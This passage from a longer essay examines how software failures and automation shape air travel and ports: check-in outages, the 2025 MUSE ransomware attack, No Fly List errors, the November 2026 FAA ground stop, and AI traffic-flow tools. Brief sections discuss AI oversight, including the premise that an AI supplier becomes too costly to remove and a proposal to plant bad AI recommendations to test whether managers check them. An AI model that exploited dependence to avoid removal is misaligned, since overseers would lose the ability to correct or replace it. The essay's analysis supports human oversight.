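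Other countries use a similar exchange to check whether a traveller has permission to enter or leave. Australia calls its version Advance Passenger Processing. When it failed in May 2017, airlines struggled to check in international passengers at Melbourne, Sydney and Brisbane, according to Computerworld's *Key passport system goes down* (2017). The immigration department had written manual procedures for airlines to follow in an outage, and sent border officers to help.

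An agent or a machine attaches a barcoded tag to each checked suitcase, and the airport's sorting system reads the barcode to send the case to the right aircraft. Without the barcode, staff have to write the tag and sort the case themselves. This happened at Bogotá on 10 November 2026, when the servers behind the shared check-in and boarding systems failed, along with the system that verifies boarding passes. Staff issued passes and bag tags by hand and checked passes at the entrances to the piers, according to Valora Analitik's *Nuevas fallas en el aeropuerto El Dorado*. Noticias RCN's *Tras nuevas fallas en El Dorado, sector aeronáutico pidió garantías* reported that passengers boarded in time despite queues and some delays.

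Finally, a scanner at the gate checks her pass against the airline's list of checked-in passengers. Some airports also scan passes at the entrance to security. At Incheon, the main airport for Seoul, these scanners started raising alarms over valid passes early on 6 November 2026. Security staff compared passes with passports by eye for passengers of 14 airlines until technicians fixed the fault 52 minutes later. 김's *인천공항 출국 시스템 또 먹통…일주일 새 3번째* reported that no flight left late.

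### Is an airport a code/space?

Dodge and Kitchin argued in 2004 that air travel as a whole is passage through code/space, from the booking website to check-in, security, the flight deck and immigration. In their view, software and place produce each other in a code/space. A row of counters is a check-in area only because of the software, and the software exists only so that people can check in there. They use the term "coded space" for a place that software merely improves, such as a street with traffic cameras.

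Software does not settle everything at an airport. Staff can sometimes let a passenger through without full documents, and smugglers get past customs. Between January and April 2007, Kitchin and Dodge travelled as passengers through ten airports to observe how people and software interacted. In one queue, an agent typed furiously at a computer that would not respond, phoned someone, and then moved everybody to another desk and logged in again. The passengers got through because the agent improvised, but he still needed a working computer.

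According to the 2004 paper, there were "no alternatives" to computerised check-in, partly because the destination airport would not accept passengers whom agents had checked in by hand. Recent failures make it possible to test this claim.

On 19 September 2025, RTX, the parent company of Collins Aerospace, discovered ransomware on systems supporting MUSE, the software that lets airlines share check-in desks and gates (RTX, 2025). Bloomberg's *Ransomware Hack Caused European Airport Delays, Canceled Flights* (2025) reported that the attack took kiosks and bag-drop machines offline, so airports had to process passengers manually. The attack disrupted airports including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin.

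Most flights still left. DW's early count for the Saturday was 29 cancelled arrivals and departures across the three airports, which had 1,105 departures scheduled. Diario y Radio Universidad Chile's *Caos en aeropuertos europeos* (2025) reported that staff in Berlin ticked off names in pencil on paper lists. Münster/Osnabrück, a smaller German airport, switched to its own system in about 30 minutes, with no effect on passengers.

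Brussels, the worst-affected airport, lost 25 of its 234 departures (11 percent) on Saturday, according to Reporter.gr's *Καθυστερήσεις πτήσεων και τη Δευτέρα στα αεροδρόμια της Ευρώπης*. The airport first asked airlines to cancel half of Sunday's 257 departures. Belga's *44 flights cancelled or diverted at Brussels Airport after cyberattack* counted 38 cancellations and six diversions in the end, while Reporter.gr gives 50 cancellations. The Brussels Times' *Cyberattack at Brussels Airport* (2025) reported 40 cancellations out of 276 on Monday and said the airport expected to lose about one flight in ten on Tuesday.

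So Dodge and Kitchin were wrong that there was no alternative, at least for these airports in 2025. Their later definition, which allows for a fallback too slow to cope, fits Brussels better, but it does not fit Berlin on the Sunday, when departure delays were back to normal although check-in was still partly manual. Whether check-in is a code/space seems to depend on how many passengers arrive and how many staff are there to process them, so the same hall could be one only when it is busy or short-staffed.

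Brussels also worked around the attack by rolling out a new check-in and boarding system ahead of its planned introduction in November. Brussels Airport (2025) says that the vast majority of flights between 20 and 28 September operated. It also reports that national strikes had prevented more than 230,000 people from flying since the start of the year. At 150 passengers per flight, the 115 departures cancelled in the first three days of the attack, using the higher count for Sunday, would have carried about 17,000 people, far fewer than the strikes had stopped from flying.

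### Incheon and Changi

An accidental network fault disrupted check-in at Incheon Airport on 30 October 2026. At about 4.30am, connections began to drop on the network of ARINC, an American aviation communications provider owned by Collins Aerospace. The Straits Times' *Incheon Airport check-in systems resume after 35 flights delayed* reported trouble at 13 airlines and delays to at least 35 flights. Three Chinese carriers came almost to a standstill, and by mid-afternoon about 1,200 people were waiting at the counters. The airport brought in about 50 extra staff to guide passengers and manage queues. Check-in resumed at about 5.20pm.

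Here too, the three airlines offered manual check-in only to passengers whose flights were about to leave, and everyone else had to wait. 세계일보's *인천공항 항공사 체크인시스템 복구…5시간여만에 발권 재개* reports that one couple travelling to Egypt through Shanghai said the delay had ruined their connections. Extra staff in the hall could keep the queue orderly, but they could not make up for agents who couldn't issue passes.

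It also took time to work out whose system had failed. On the day, 세계일보 reported faults in both ARINC's network and TravelSky, the three Chinese carriers' ticketing system. The TravelSky fault continued after the network had recovered. Ten days later, 김 traced the failure to ARINC-managed network equipment at the airport. By then, the number of airlines known to have had unstable connections had grown to 44, including 11 Chinese carriers that had been unable to check in passengers for about five hours.

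Incheon has used ARINC's shared check-in system since 2014, and a similar failure in June 2018 delayed 18 flights and forced staff to issue tickets by hand. The Korea Times' *Incheon airport's network fiasco raises questions over crisis readiness* (2026) says that replacing the system would be difficult because more than 300 airlines and around 150 airports use it. That dependence looks like it could give a supplier power, but there is no sign that ARINC gained any from this failure. Airlines began considering claims against ARINC for the cost of the delays, and the company promised regular inspections.

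Three days after the Incheon fault, kiosks at Singapore's Changi Airport stopped working because they could not receive responses from governments. Changi's operator blamed a "global disruption" in Advance Passenger Processing. AsiaOne's *'Global disruption' causes outage of some check-in kiosks at Changi Airport* (2026) describes this process as collecting and validating travellers' immigration information and authorisation. The failure began at about 8.30am and check-in returned to normal at around 11am, although kiosks for a few airlines stayed down longer.

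The Straits Times' *Some airlines hit by self-service check-in kiosk disruption at Changi Airport* describes a passenger whose kiosk printed a slip directing her to the counter, where she waited 10 to 15 minutes. At 10.15am, a man booked on an 11.45am flight to Jakarta was not sure he would catch it, but it left on schedule. The article found no flights that appeared delayed by the outage. The longest queue it reported was about 50 people, for an airline with six or seven open counters.

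### Why the fallback worked

In most of these cases only one layer failed, and staff could work around it using the others. The attack on MUSE blocked shared desks and bag drops but did not erase airlines' bookings, so staff could still list who was due to fly. A passenger at Brussels told reporters that his day had been normal, and that people who had bags to drop or had not checked in online might have waited a little.

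Self-service can make a failure easier to handle. Suppose it takes five minutes to check in one passenger by hand. Two agents would need seven and a half hours to check in a full flight of 180. If two-thirds of the passengers already have passes on their phones and no bags to drop, the same two agents need only two and a half hours. If the airline has responded to online check-in by employing one agent instead of two, that agent needs five hours.

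During an outage, permission to use manual methods matters as much as having staff to carry them out. An agent can write out a boarding pass by hand, but it is useless if security, the gate or the destination country will not accept it. Australia's written procedures for outages address part of this problem. A different government check failed at Incheon on 3 November, when airlines could not receive passenger information from the Justice Ministry's screening system for about two hours, and some flights left late. An industry official quoted by The Korea Times wanted better backup networks, clearly defined manual procedures, and regular tests involving airlines and outside suppliers.

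Manual fallback is also weaker for air traffic control than for check-in, because aircraft in flight cannot wait, as passengers can, while staff switch to pen and paper. Six days before Bogotá's check-in servers failed, the screens its air traffic controllers use to follow aircraft went down, which disrupted several Colombian airports.

The paper fallback also reduces an attacker's bargaining power. Unlike a crash, the ransomware attack on MUSE involved someone who could offer to end the disruption for a price, and each flight that left on paper made that offer less valuable. An attacker could demand much more from an airport with no paper lists or spare staff. Police in Britain arrested a man within days, but Berlin was still struggling to restore its check-in and baggage systems on 24 September, according to Reuters' *Collins Aerospace working on restoring software for airlines hit by cyberattack*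 (2025).

### Who may not fly

Watchlists are a much clearer example of control than outages. Even when every computer is working, Secure Flight can stop one passenger from boarding while the others board. The agent at the counter cannot overrule it, even when the mistake is obvious.

A screening centre run by the FBI, not the software, decides whom to put on the watchlists, based on nominations from American agencies. The No Fly List bars people from boarding, while a separate list marks people for extra screening. The TSA matches passengers against these lists, and airlines must obey the result. Collins Aerospace, which may supply the desk where a passenger learns that she cannot fly, has no say in the decision.

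Mistakes can occur both in matching passengers to a list and in compiling the list. A passenger who has the same name as somebody on a list can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme for a number to enter when she books, which helps Secure Flight tell the two apart. In 2004 an FBI agent misread a nomination form and ticked the wrong boxes, which put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly List. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. She sued, and in 2014 a federal judge, William Alsup, ordered the government to correct its records. He said such errors spread from one government database to another, like a bad credit report that never goes away.

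Check-in agents could not have corrected Ibrahim's record, however careful they were, because the computers were correctly applying a mistake a person had made. An agent can resolve an identity problem at the keyboard only with the authority to change the result the system returns.

For years the US government would neither confirm nor deny that a person was on the No Fly List. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal court in Oregon held that this violated travellers' constitutional right to due process because it left them without a fair way to challenge their listing. The government then changed its procedure so that US citizens and permanent residents who have been refused boarding can ask whether they are on the list, and may receive an unclassified summary of the reasons and send a response. The head of the TSA makes the final decision. A federal appeals court upheld the new procedure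 in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), although the procedure allows the government to withhold some of its reasons and evidence.

The government has also tried to end lawsuits by removing plaintiffs from the No Fly List. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let one such case continue because the government had not shown that Yonas Fikre could do the same things again without being put back on the list.

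In these cases officials used software, and a better matching program would leave them in charge. That would change if an AI chose the names and the screening centre approved whatever it proposed. Officials might not know why the AI had picked someone, so they would find it harder to give the reasons that courts demand. Robbins's view that opaque systems should not decide who may board a plane therefore seems sensible. Even with human decisions and paper forms, it took Ibrahim nine years to get one wrongly ticked form corrected.

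### How travellers adapt

Travellers now do much of the typing that Arthur's check-in agent did in 1990. Kitchin and Dodge quote a Continental Airlines employee who said kiosk check-in took 66 seconds on average, or 30 without bags. They also watched people use 40 new kiosks in Los Angeles, with only a couple of agents on hand. The airline saved staff time there partly by using passengers' time. One woman looked bewildered by the screen, was afraid to continue in case she made a mistake, and waited for help.

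Most people learn to use a kiosk after a few trips, and many prefer it to a queue. Changi plans to add more self-service check-in when it upgrades Terminal 3, and to test technology there for a much larger terminal due in the mid-2030s, according to The Straits Times' *Changi Airport T3 to undergo major upgrade* (2026). The announcement did not mention closing staffed counters, but if Changi does close some, fewer will be available the next time its kiosks fail.

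Some people find it harder to adapt because the forms do not fit their names. Many people in southern India and Indonesia have only one name, while airline systems expect two. American visas give such a traveller's first name as "FNU", for "first name unknown", and she may have to book under it so that her ticket matches her documents. She does not have to change her name, as people in the Philippines did under Clavería, but she does have to travel under a placeholder.

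The old way can also remain available for a fee. Since February 2026 the TSA has charged travellers $45 for an alternative identity check if they arrive at a checkpoint without acceptable identification. They can still fly if the check succeeds, but the fee is a strong reason to carry a document that the machines accept.

Face recognition demands less effort, since the traveller only has to look at a camera. At many American checkpoints, software compares her face with the photograph on her identity document. If the software wrongly rejects her, she usually has to wait while an officer looks at the document, whereas an impostor it wrongly accepts is a danger to others.

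In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-recognition algorithms for differences between demographic groups. For many algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others, with high rates for West African, East African and East Asian faces and low rates for eastern European ones. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data explain part of the gap. Wrongful rejections usually varied by less than a factor of three, and the most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps.

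At a checkpoint, then, the largest gaps that NIST found would mainly help impostors who resemble the rightful holder, rather than delay honest travellers. If police used the same software to search for a suspect, however, a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest. In a 2021 simulation of boarding, NIST found that the seven best algorithms recognised at least 99.5 percent of passengers at the first attempt from a single stored photograph. At that rate, about one passenger on a flight of 200 would need a manual check, so keeping somebody at the gate to do it would cost little.

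Whether a traveller can refuse face recognition depends on the checkpoint and on her citizenship. The TSA says that it is voluntary at its checkpoints, and that anyone who declines can have an officer compare her face with her document without losing her place in the queue. In practice, she has to know she can decline, and tell an officer who can delay her while other people wait behind her. American citizens leaving the country can also ask for a manual passport check. Non-citizens cannot refuse, because a rule in force since December 2025 lets border officers require a photograph from any non-citizen who enters or leaves, so a low refusal rate among them would not show that they consent.

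Some travellers adapt well enough to use the rules to their own advantage. *Hacking code/space* (Graham, 2018) presents a study that Graham wrote with the geographer Matthew Zook about "airline hackers", who look for combinations of rules that airlines did not foresee. One of the researchers bought 50 kilos of cheese to collect American Airlines coupons. Londoners do something similar on a smaller scale. Their fares depend on which concentric zones they pass through, and one Overground line crosses the city from west to east within a single zone, so a very long journey can cost as little as a local one.

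Zook and Graham conclude that people can manipulate the code/space meant to restrict them, and that "we need not do everything that the machines tell us to do". The cheese example supports this for prices and rewards. But they acknowledge that the hackers mostly seek personal gain, that the methods take a lot of time, and that other people can bear the consequences. A hacker also has to study the airline's rules far more closely than an ordinary passenger. She gets a cheaper seat by supplying exactly the inputs that the software rewards, and she still needs clearance from Secure Flight to board.

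## The United States ground stop of November 2026

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide. The ground stop began with a technician installing a router, and it was the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Passengers across the country had passed every airport check but could not leave. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) describes a woman who was already on board at Chicago O'Hare when the order came. Another, at Dallas Fort Worth, learned of it from the news on her phone while the sign in front of her still showed boarding in 16 minutes.

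### A router in Arkansas

Several controllers guide an airliner during a flight. The airport tower directs take-off, an approach facility guides the aircraft as it climbs, and one or more of 22 regional centres handle the long high-altitude part of the flight. Bohrer and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights*, explain that controllers at the centres talk to aircraft through remote radio sites, which they reach over telecommunications lines. A fault on the ground can therefore interrupt radio contact with a distant aircraft.

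L3Harris Technologies, a defence contractor, owns and operates this network, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. The company was replacing old copper lines with fibre and installing new routers, which pass data between parts of a network. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the account that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress. A technician tried to install a router at El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, failed, and suspended the job. When he returned on 13 November, the main fibre line had a fault he didn't know about, and the router could not configure itself properly. He forced the installation through, which set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, and the flood spread across the network.

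The FAA also traced traffic to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, which had received new equipment about three weeks earlier. MeriTalk reports that the work in El Dorado appeared to trigger the trouble there. Older equipment on the network was getting about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, blamed a loop of data. In a loop, a router sends a message to its neighbours, they send it back, and the router sends it out again, so the network can fill up even when no new data is added. According to Duffy's account in IBTimes UK's *'We Don't Buy That'*, newer equipment kept working, but the older hardware could not handle the traffic.

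Controllers began losing radio contact and radar data intermittently at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern. The trouble affected 17 of the 22 regional centres and several approach facilities. The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026) puts the order to stop departures at 3:54 p.m. L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo, and the FAA switched off a broadcasting function on the routers there and on about 60 similar ones. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m., 4 hours and 21 minutes after the order and about four and three-quarter hours after the first trouble. The different starting points probably explain why some reports give four hours and others nearly five.

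### How many flights

The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations on 13 November, including 9,082 by major airlines. It said the ground stop had not directly caused all the cancellations. Nearly 7,000 delays the day before had probably already left some aircraft and crews in the wrong place.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* gives a lower count of 9,132 cancellations and about 7,030 delays, from the tracking site FlightAware. This count is close to the FAA's figure for major airlines, so smaller operators may account for most of the difference between the totals. An earlier FlightAware figure of 5,000 cancellations was taken at 8 p.m., before the stop had ended.

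Aircraft and crews then had to get back to where their next flights started. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports more than 18,000 cancellations over three days and more than 1.5 million affected passengers. The stop lasted less than five hours but disrupted the whole weekend. The network was stable again by Friday night, so its condition did not cause the later cancellations.

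### Whose error?

L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. It said it had asked the manufacturer to modify the software. The routers came from Juniper, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). HPE said the routers seemed to have worked as intended and "did not fail", and on 1 December it said it had received no request for a software change, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

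Bedford told a House subcommittee that day that it was a bad installation. Duffy told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that it was "our vendor's error" and that the router was sound. But Bedford also said the episode had revealed a vulnerability in the network, which the FAA would fix. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) quotes him promising better surveillance of the contractor.

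These explanations are mostly compatible, since a technician may have forced through a bad installation of a router that was not faulty but did not work well with older ones. The disagreement is over which of these to call the cause, and therefore who should pay. Engineers could test L3Harris's explanation by connecting the same types of router in a laboratory, over an undamaged line and with the correct configuration. If the network still floods, the incompatibility is a real problem, but if it floods only with a damaged line and a forced installation, the case against L3Harris is stronger. In either case, the design would still be at fault for allowing one remote site to disrupt 17 centres.

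Some air traffic controllers doubted the official story from the start, because they expected this kind of work to happen at night. The FAA replied that it does maintenance mostly at night at major facilities, but typically by day at remote sites. Duffy admitted to senators that his department had wrongly expected work at El Dorado to have little or no effect on national airspace.

Duffy has also used the failure to argue for more money, nearly doubling his request for modernising air traffic control to $50 billion, on top of the $12.5 billion that Congress approved in 2025. The controllers' union likewise blames years of underinvestment, as well as a shortage of several thousand controllers, according to *NATCA president outlines cause of disastrous airline ground stop* (Gruenberg, 2026). The flood came from the upgrade, although old equipment did make the network vulnerable. The upgrade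 was still at an early stage. L3Harris had told lawmakers that 69 new routers were operating, and the plan is to convert more than 3,600. The FAA has suspended further installations.

Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and to audit the FAA's oversight of it. The questions include whether the company broke its contract or submitted false claims, according to UA.News' *US transport secretary seeks L3Harris probe after flight halt*.

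### How 3,500 aircraft landed

Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures, and all of them landed safely, mainly because the network never failed completely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, so controllers could still follow and direct traffic, though less reliably than usual.

Controllers also had other ways to reach a pilot. Chokshi lists backup and emergency frequencies, text messages and satellite links in *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights*. Controllers in a tower can signal with coloured lights, which a pilot acknowledges by rocking the wings. Pilots can talk to one another by radio, and onboard equipment shows them other aircraft nearby.

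If all of this fails, the pilot follows a procedure set by American regulations. A pilot in clear weather stays in it and lands as soon as practicable. A pilot in cloud keeps to the last route the controller assigned and flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the minimum for that stretch of the route, and any the controller had said to expect. The controller knows the same rules, so she can predict where the silent aircraft will go and keep others out of its way.

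Controllers had a harder test in 2025, when the facility in Philadelphia that guides aircraft into Newark twice lost both radar and radio, for as long as 90 seconds. ABC News' *This redundant aviation safety net helps keep planes safe* quotes a controller telling a FedEx crew that "our scopes just went black again" while handing the flight to someone else. No aircraft collided, but five to seven controllers went on trauma leave after the first failure. Because of the lost staff, the FAA limited Newark to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour, down from 38 or 39 of each.

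Air traffic controllers used their manual fallback to get aircraft out of the sky, a different purpose from that of the paper lists at Brussels and Berlin, which kept flights leaving. Nick Daniels, the president of the controllers' union, said the way to reduce the risk was to spread aircraft out and keep them on the ground. Each landing left controllers with one fewer aircraft to handle, as long as no others took off. The ground stop was therefore part of the fallback, and refusing to order one for fear of cancellations would have made the afternoon much more dangerous.

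The number of aircraft in the air therefore matters, because a backup that can land 3,500 might not be able to land 5,000 with the same controllers. If better software lets each controller handle more flights, the backup will have to handle more when the main system fails.

The tools controllers fall back on are changing too. In February 2026 the tower at Washington's Reagan National Airport replaced paper flight strips, the slips controllers use to track each flight, with electronic ones, according to the FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Debuts DCA's Upgrade* (2026). The electronic strips should be safer and quicker while the screens work. If the screens fail, controllers can go back to paper if they keep some and practise with it.

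Old equipment is not the better backup, since it was what failed on 13 November, but new equipment alone is not enough either. In September 2026 builders cut a fibre line in New Jersey, and when a circuit at a regional facility failed, its operators had no other backup. Airlines cancelled more than 430 flights, according to Demirjian's *Ground stop highlights chronic vulnerabilities in US air traffic system*. A second line along a different route would have helped more than a faster line.

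### What L3Harris could and could not do

The episode is a very clear case of the power to halt. The network of L3Harris, a private company, became unstable, and within half an hour no airline in the country could send out an ordinary flight. But L3Harris held this power by accident. It did not choose the moment or ask for anything, and it then faced a federal investigation.

The FAA decided which flights went, a choice L3Harris could not make. It kept critical military, police and life-saving flights moving and considered international flights case by case. Fox 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026) lists stops for American Airlines in September 2025 and July 2026 and for Alaska Airlines in July 2025, each after the airline's own technology had failed. These stops show that the FAA can ground one airline while the others fly, which an outage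 such as Tokyo's in 2003 could not show. During the government shutdown of November 2025, the FAA also ordered traffic cuts at 40 major airports, starting at 4 percent. It has legal power to refuse and steer traffic in these ways, and could exercise that power by telephone.

L3Harris holds the records of the installation, an advantage that might outlast the outage. Duffy complained that the company would not hand them over, saying, "I can't get the logs because they own it." L3Harris replied that it had given the FAA full access and that officials had been reviewing the logs at its headquarters since 14 November. Even by the company's account, the government had to go to a contractor's office to find out what had happened to its own airspace. Bedford said the FAA had not been able to interview the technician.

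The FAA is also reluctant to replace L3Harris. Duffy suggested paying another company, such as AT&T or Verizon, to oversee L3Harris's work, but said that changing contractors could introduce more risk, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. The fourth premise of the argument about AI, that removal becomes too expensive, therefore applies here even though no AI is involved. This reluctance has given L3Harris some security as a supplier, but no say over where aircraft go. A contract that gave the FAA its own live copy of the logs would cheaply remove part of L3Harris's advantage.

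### A missing number

On 16 November, three days after the ground stop, United Airlines' weight-and-balance system failed. United had working aircraft and available crews, and air traffic control was functioning, but the aircraft could not leave without their weight-and-balance figures.

The number matters because an aircraft that is too heavy, or too heavy at one end, may not fly safely. Before each departure an airline has to work out the total weight and the centre of gravity, the point at which the loaded aircraft would balance. Moving a load of weight *w* a distance *d* along an aircraft of total weight *W* shifts the centre of gravity by *wd/W*. If loaders put 1,000 kg of bags 15 metres further back than planned in a 70-tonne aircraft, the centre of gravity moves back by about 21 centimetres. The permitted range on a single-aisle jet is only around a metre. Pilots cannot check the weight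 or the centre of gravity by looking at the aircraft, but they need the centre of gravity to set the tail for take-off and the weight to work out the speed at which to lift off.

A trained person can do the calculation on paper with a passenger list, a bag count and the fuel figure. But an airline with thousands of flights a day would need a great many such people, each with up-to-date figures and permission to sign the result. Without them, a failure in software that only adds and divides can stop the airline's flights, because taking off on a guess would be worse than waiting.

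United's failure stopped one airline's aircraft, while L3Harris's stopped everyone's. In both cases, people on the spot could see that nothing was wrong with the aircraft, but they lacked information they could not safely do without. A gate agent can let through a passenger she knows in an emergency, but a pilot cannot tell from local knowledge what is in the hold.

### Software that sets the order

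In air traffic, steering means deciding when each aircraft leaves and by what route. Software already does some of this under a simple rule. When bad weather reduces the number of landings an airport can handle, the FAA can hold flights at their departure airports, so that they wait on the ground instead of circling. The software gives each flight the next free landing slot, in order of scheduled arrival. If 60 flights are due in an hour, one a minute, and the airport can take only one every two minutes, the first lands on time, the 31st is half an hour late and the 60th is 59 minutes late. Airlines may then swap slots among their own flights, for example to shorten the delay for one full of connecting passengers.

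FAA staff decide when to limit landings and how many to allow, and a rule sets the order. An airline that thinks it was treated unfairly can check the list.

The FAA now wants AI to help manage the flow of traffic. Its $875 million system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART), is made by Air Space Intelligence. In the week of the ground stop, the FAA announced that it would now use SMART in the airspace of all 22 regional centres to reduce delays and fuel consumption. Common Dreams' *'Duffy Lied'* (2026) reports that, after the network failed, the company denied that SMART was involved and Duffy said the system was "not even plugged in". His remark seems to contradict the announcement, unless the FAA had announced a start that had not yet happened. None of the later evidence about the routers suggests that SMART was involved.

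Under American regulations, the pilot in command has final authority over the operation of the aircraft and may deviate from a controller's instructions in an emergency. Controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart. A system like SMART could influence what both do without changing their legal authority. If it proposes departure times and routes hours ahead, and traffic managers accept them, much of what the controller and the pilot will do is decided before they start work. The goals of fewer delays and less fuel do not determine whose decision stands when SMART and a traffic manager disagree.

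They also require a choice that the old rule avoided. Delaying one large aircraft by 20 minutes may save ten small ones five minutes each, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give each aircraft's delay. If officials set those weights, they use the software to influence which flights wait. If a model learns them from past traffic, it may favour whichever airlines did well before, even though nobody chose that. One check would be to rerun a day's traffic with two airlines' names swapped. If each airline's delays move with its name, the model is treating the airlines differently for no operational reason.

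The FAA could also plant bad proposals to see whether managers object, as with Sotala's infallible adviser, though it should do this in a simulator. The shortage of controllers makes the test more urgent, because an overworked manager has the strongest reason to accept a plausible plan without reading it.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

The fallback of 13 November needed pilots who could act sensibly when help from the ground was patchy. Autopilots now handle most of an airline flight, and researchers have used simulators to test whether pilots lose the ability to fly manually. These tests are among the best evidence on adaptation because they measure what people can still do when the autopilot is off.

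Stephen Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded the flying, and asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were still mostly good at reading the instruments and handling the controls, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks. Without the moving map, some lost track of where they were, or had difficulty deciding what to do next or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

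Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found a greater decline in manual flying skill itself in *Flying the Needles* (2016). They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots, both captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets, fly an approach by hand using only the basic needles that show deviation from the correct path. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the path. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did.

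The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Casner's team judged whether 16 pilots could still fly acceptably, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations in a sample nearly eight times as large. A pilot can fly a little less precisely and still land safely. The comparison between fleets is imperfect because long-haul and short-haul pilots fly different aircraft. Lack of practice is still a plausible explanation, and an airline could test it by giving some long-haul pilots extra hand-flying for six months and comparing them with colleagues who had none.

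Casner's finding seems the more worrying one for fallback, because when automation fails, the pilot has to notice the failure and work out where the aircraft is before needing manual flying skills. Surprise makes this worse. In an earlier experiment, Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded well when the emergency came as it had in training, but less appropriately and much less consistently when it came unexpectedly. Rehearsed drills may therefore make a fallback look more reliable than it is, at airports and ports as well as in cockpits.

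Regulators have responded mainly with advice. In 2013 the FAA told airlines that continuous use of automatic flight systems does not reinforce manual skills, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Its 2022 guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path again recommends regular opportunities for manual flying. It also covers monitoring the automation. The guidance is not binding. The binding rule on recent experience requires an airline pilot to make three take-offs and three landings in 90 days, and time in an approved simulator can count. On a long-haul flight with a crew of three or four pilots, only one of them makes the landing.

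## Container shipping and ports

Ports depend on their records even more than airports do. When Brussels Airport's check-in systems failed, staff could still ask passengers who they were and where they were going. A container is a locked steel box that looks like thousands of others in the same yard, and without a record of its number, position and destination, dockers cannot tell what it holds. Companies and governments have spent years arguing over who should keep those records and who should build the machines that act on them.

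### One container through Rotterdam

Suppose a factory in Vietnam sells a container of garden chairs to a shop in Utrecht. The factory books space with a shipping line, which supplies an empty container. The container already has a number that software can read and check, made up of four letters, six digits and a final check digit. Each letter has a fixed value, and each character counts twice as much as the one before it. The check digit is the remainder when the total is divided by 11. For CSQU305438 the total is 6,185, so the check digit is 3. If a camera misreads the 5 as a 6, the remainder is 1, which doesn't match the check digit, so the software can flag the mistake.

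The shipping line must send European customs a description of the cargo at least 24 hours before loading. Customs can then order the line not to load it. An official in Europe can therefore stop a single container on a quay in Vietnam, much as Secure Flight lets US officials refuse a passenger.

The line's planners also draw up a stowage plan, which gives every container a slot on the ship. Heavy containers go low to keep the ship stable, and containers for the next port go where a crane can reach them without moving the others. The terminal in Rotterdam receives the plan before the ship arrives.

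The ship might dock at Maasvlakte II, a terminal opened in 2015 by APM Terminals, the port business of the shipping group Maersk. A quay crane with no driver on board unloads the container. ABB's *Pushing automation to the limit* describes the technology. Software makes about 80 percent of the crane movements and people make the rest by remote control, according to APM Terminals' *Our Terminal*.

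The crane puts the container on a driverless vehicle. Forkliftaction's *APM selects machines for new terminal* describes vehicles that carry two containers at 22 kilometres an hour and navigate using a grid of transponders. The vehicle leaves the container on a rack, so it does not have to wait for the automated crane that takes the container to a stack, train or truck.

Before a truck can collect a container, customs must clear it, the shipping line must agree to release it, and the haulier must announce the visit. In Rotterdam these messages go through Portbase, the port's shared data system. In Arthur's Rotterdam example, clerks with clipboards once did much of this work, but now the truck driver may be the first person in the port to come near the container.

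Fences keep people out of the automated part of the yard, which makes it an envelope in Floridi's sense. The Dutch built Maasvlakte II on land reclaimed from the sea, so the fences, unlike a road closure, didn't exclude anyone who used to walk there.

### What the terminal's software decides

A program called a *terminal operating system* coordinates all this. It tracks every container, works out the order in which cranes should unload the ship, and assigns each container a vehicle and a place in the yard. According to Dill (2015), Navis supplied this kind of system for Rotterdam's new terminals, and TBA supplied simulations for setting it up.

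The choice of stack matters because a crane has to move any containers on top of the one a driver wants. If trucks turn up in random order, that container is equally likely to be at any level of a stack of five, so the crane has to move two others on average. If the system has a record that the truck is coming the next morning, it can have the container put on top overnight, when the cranes are less busy.

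Terminals therefore have a good reason to control when trucks arrive, and many require hauliers to book a slot. The booking software directs people as well as machines. A haulier who would have come at nine in the morning may have to send a driver at three if that is the only slot left. The operator of Durban Gateway Terminal, the largest container terminal in South Africa, plans to replace its booking system with one called Navigate, according to Daily Maverick's *Port in peril* (2026). The minister of transport had visited after freight companies complained loudly, and truck bookings were on the agenda for the talks that followed.

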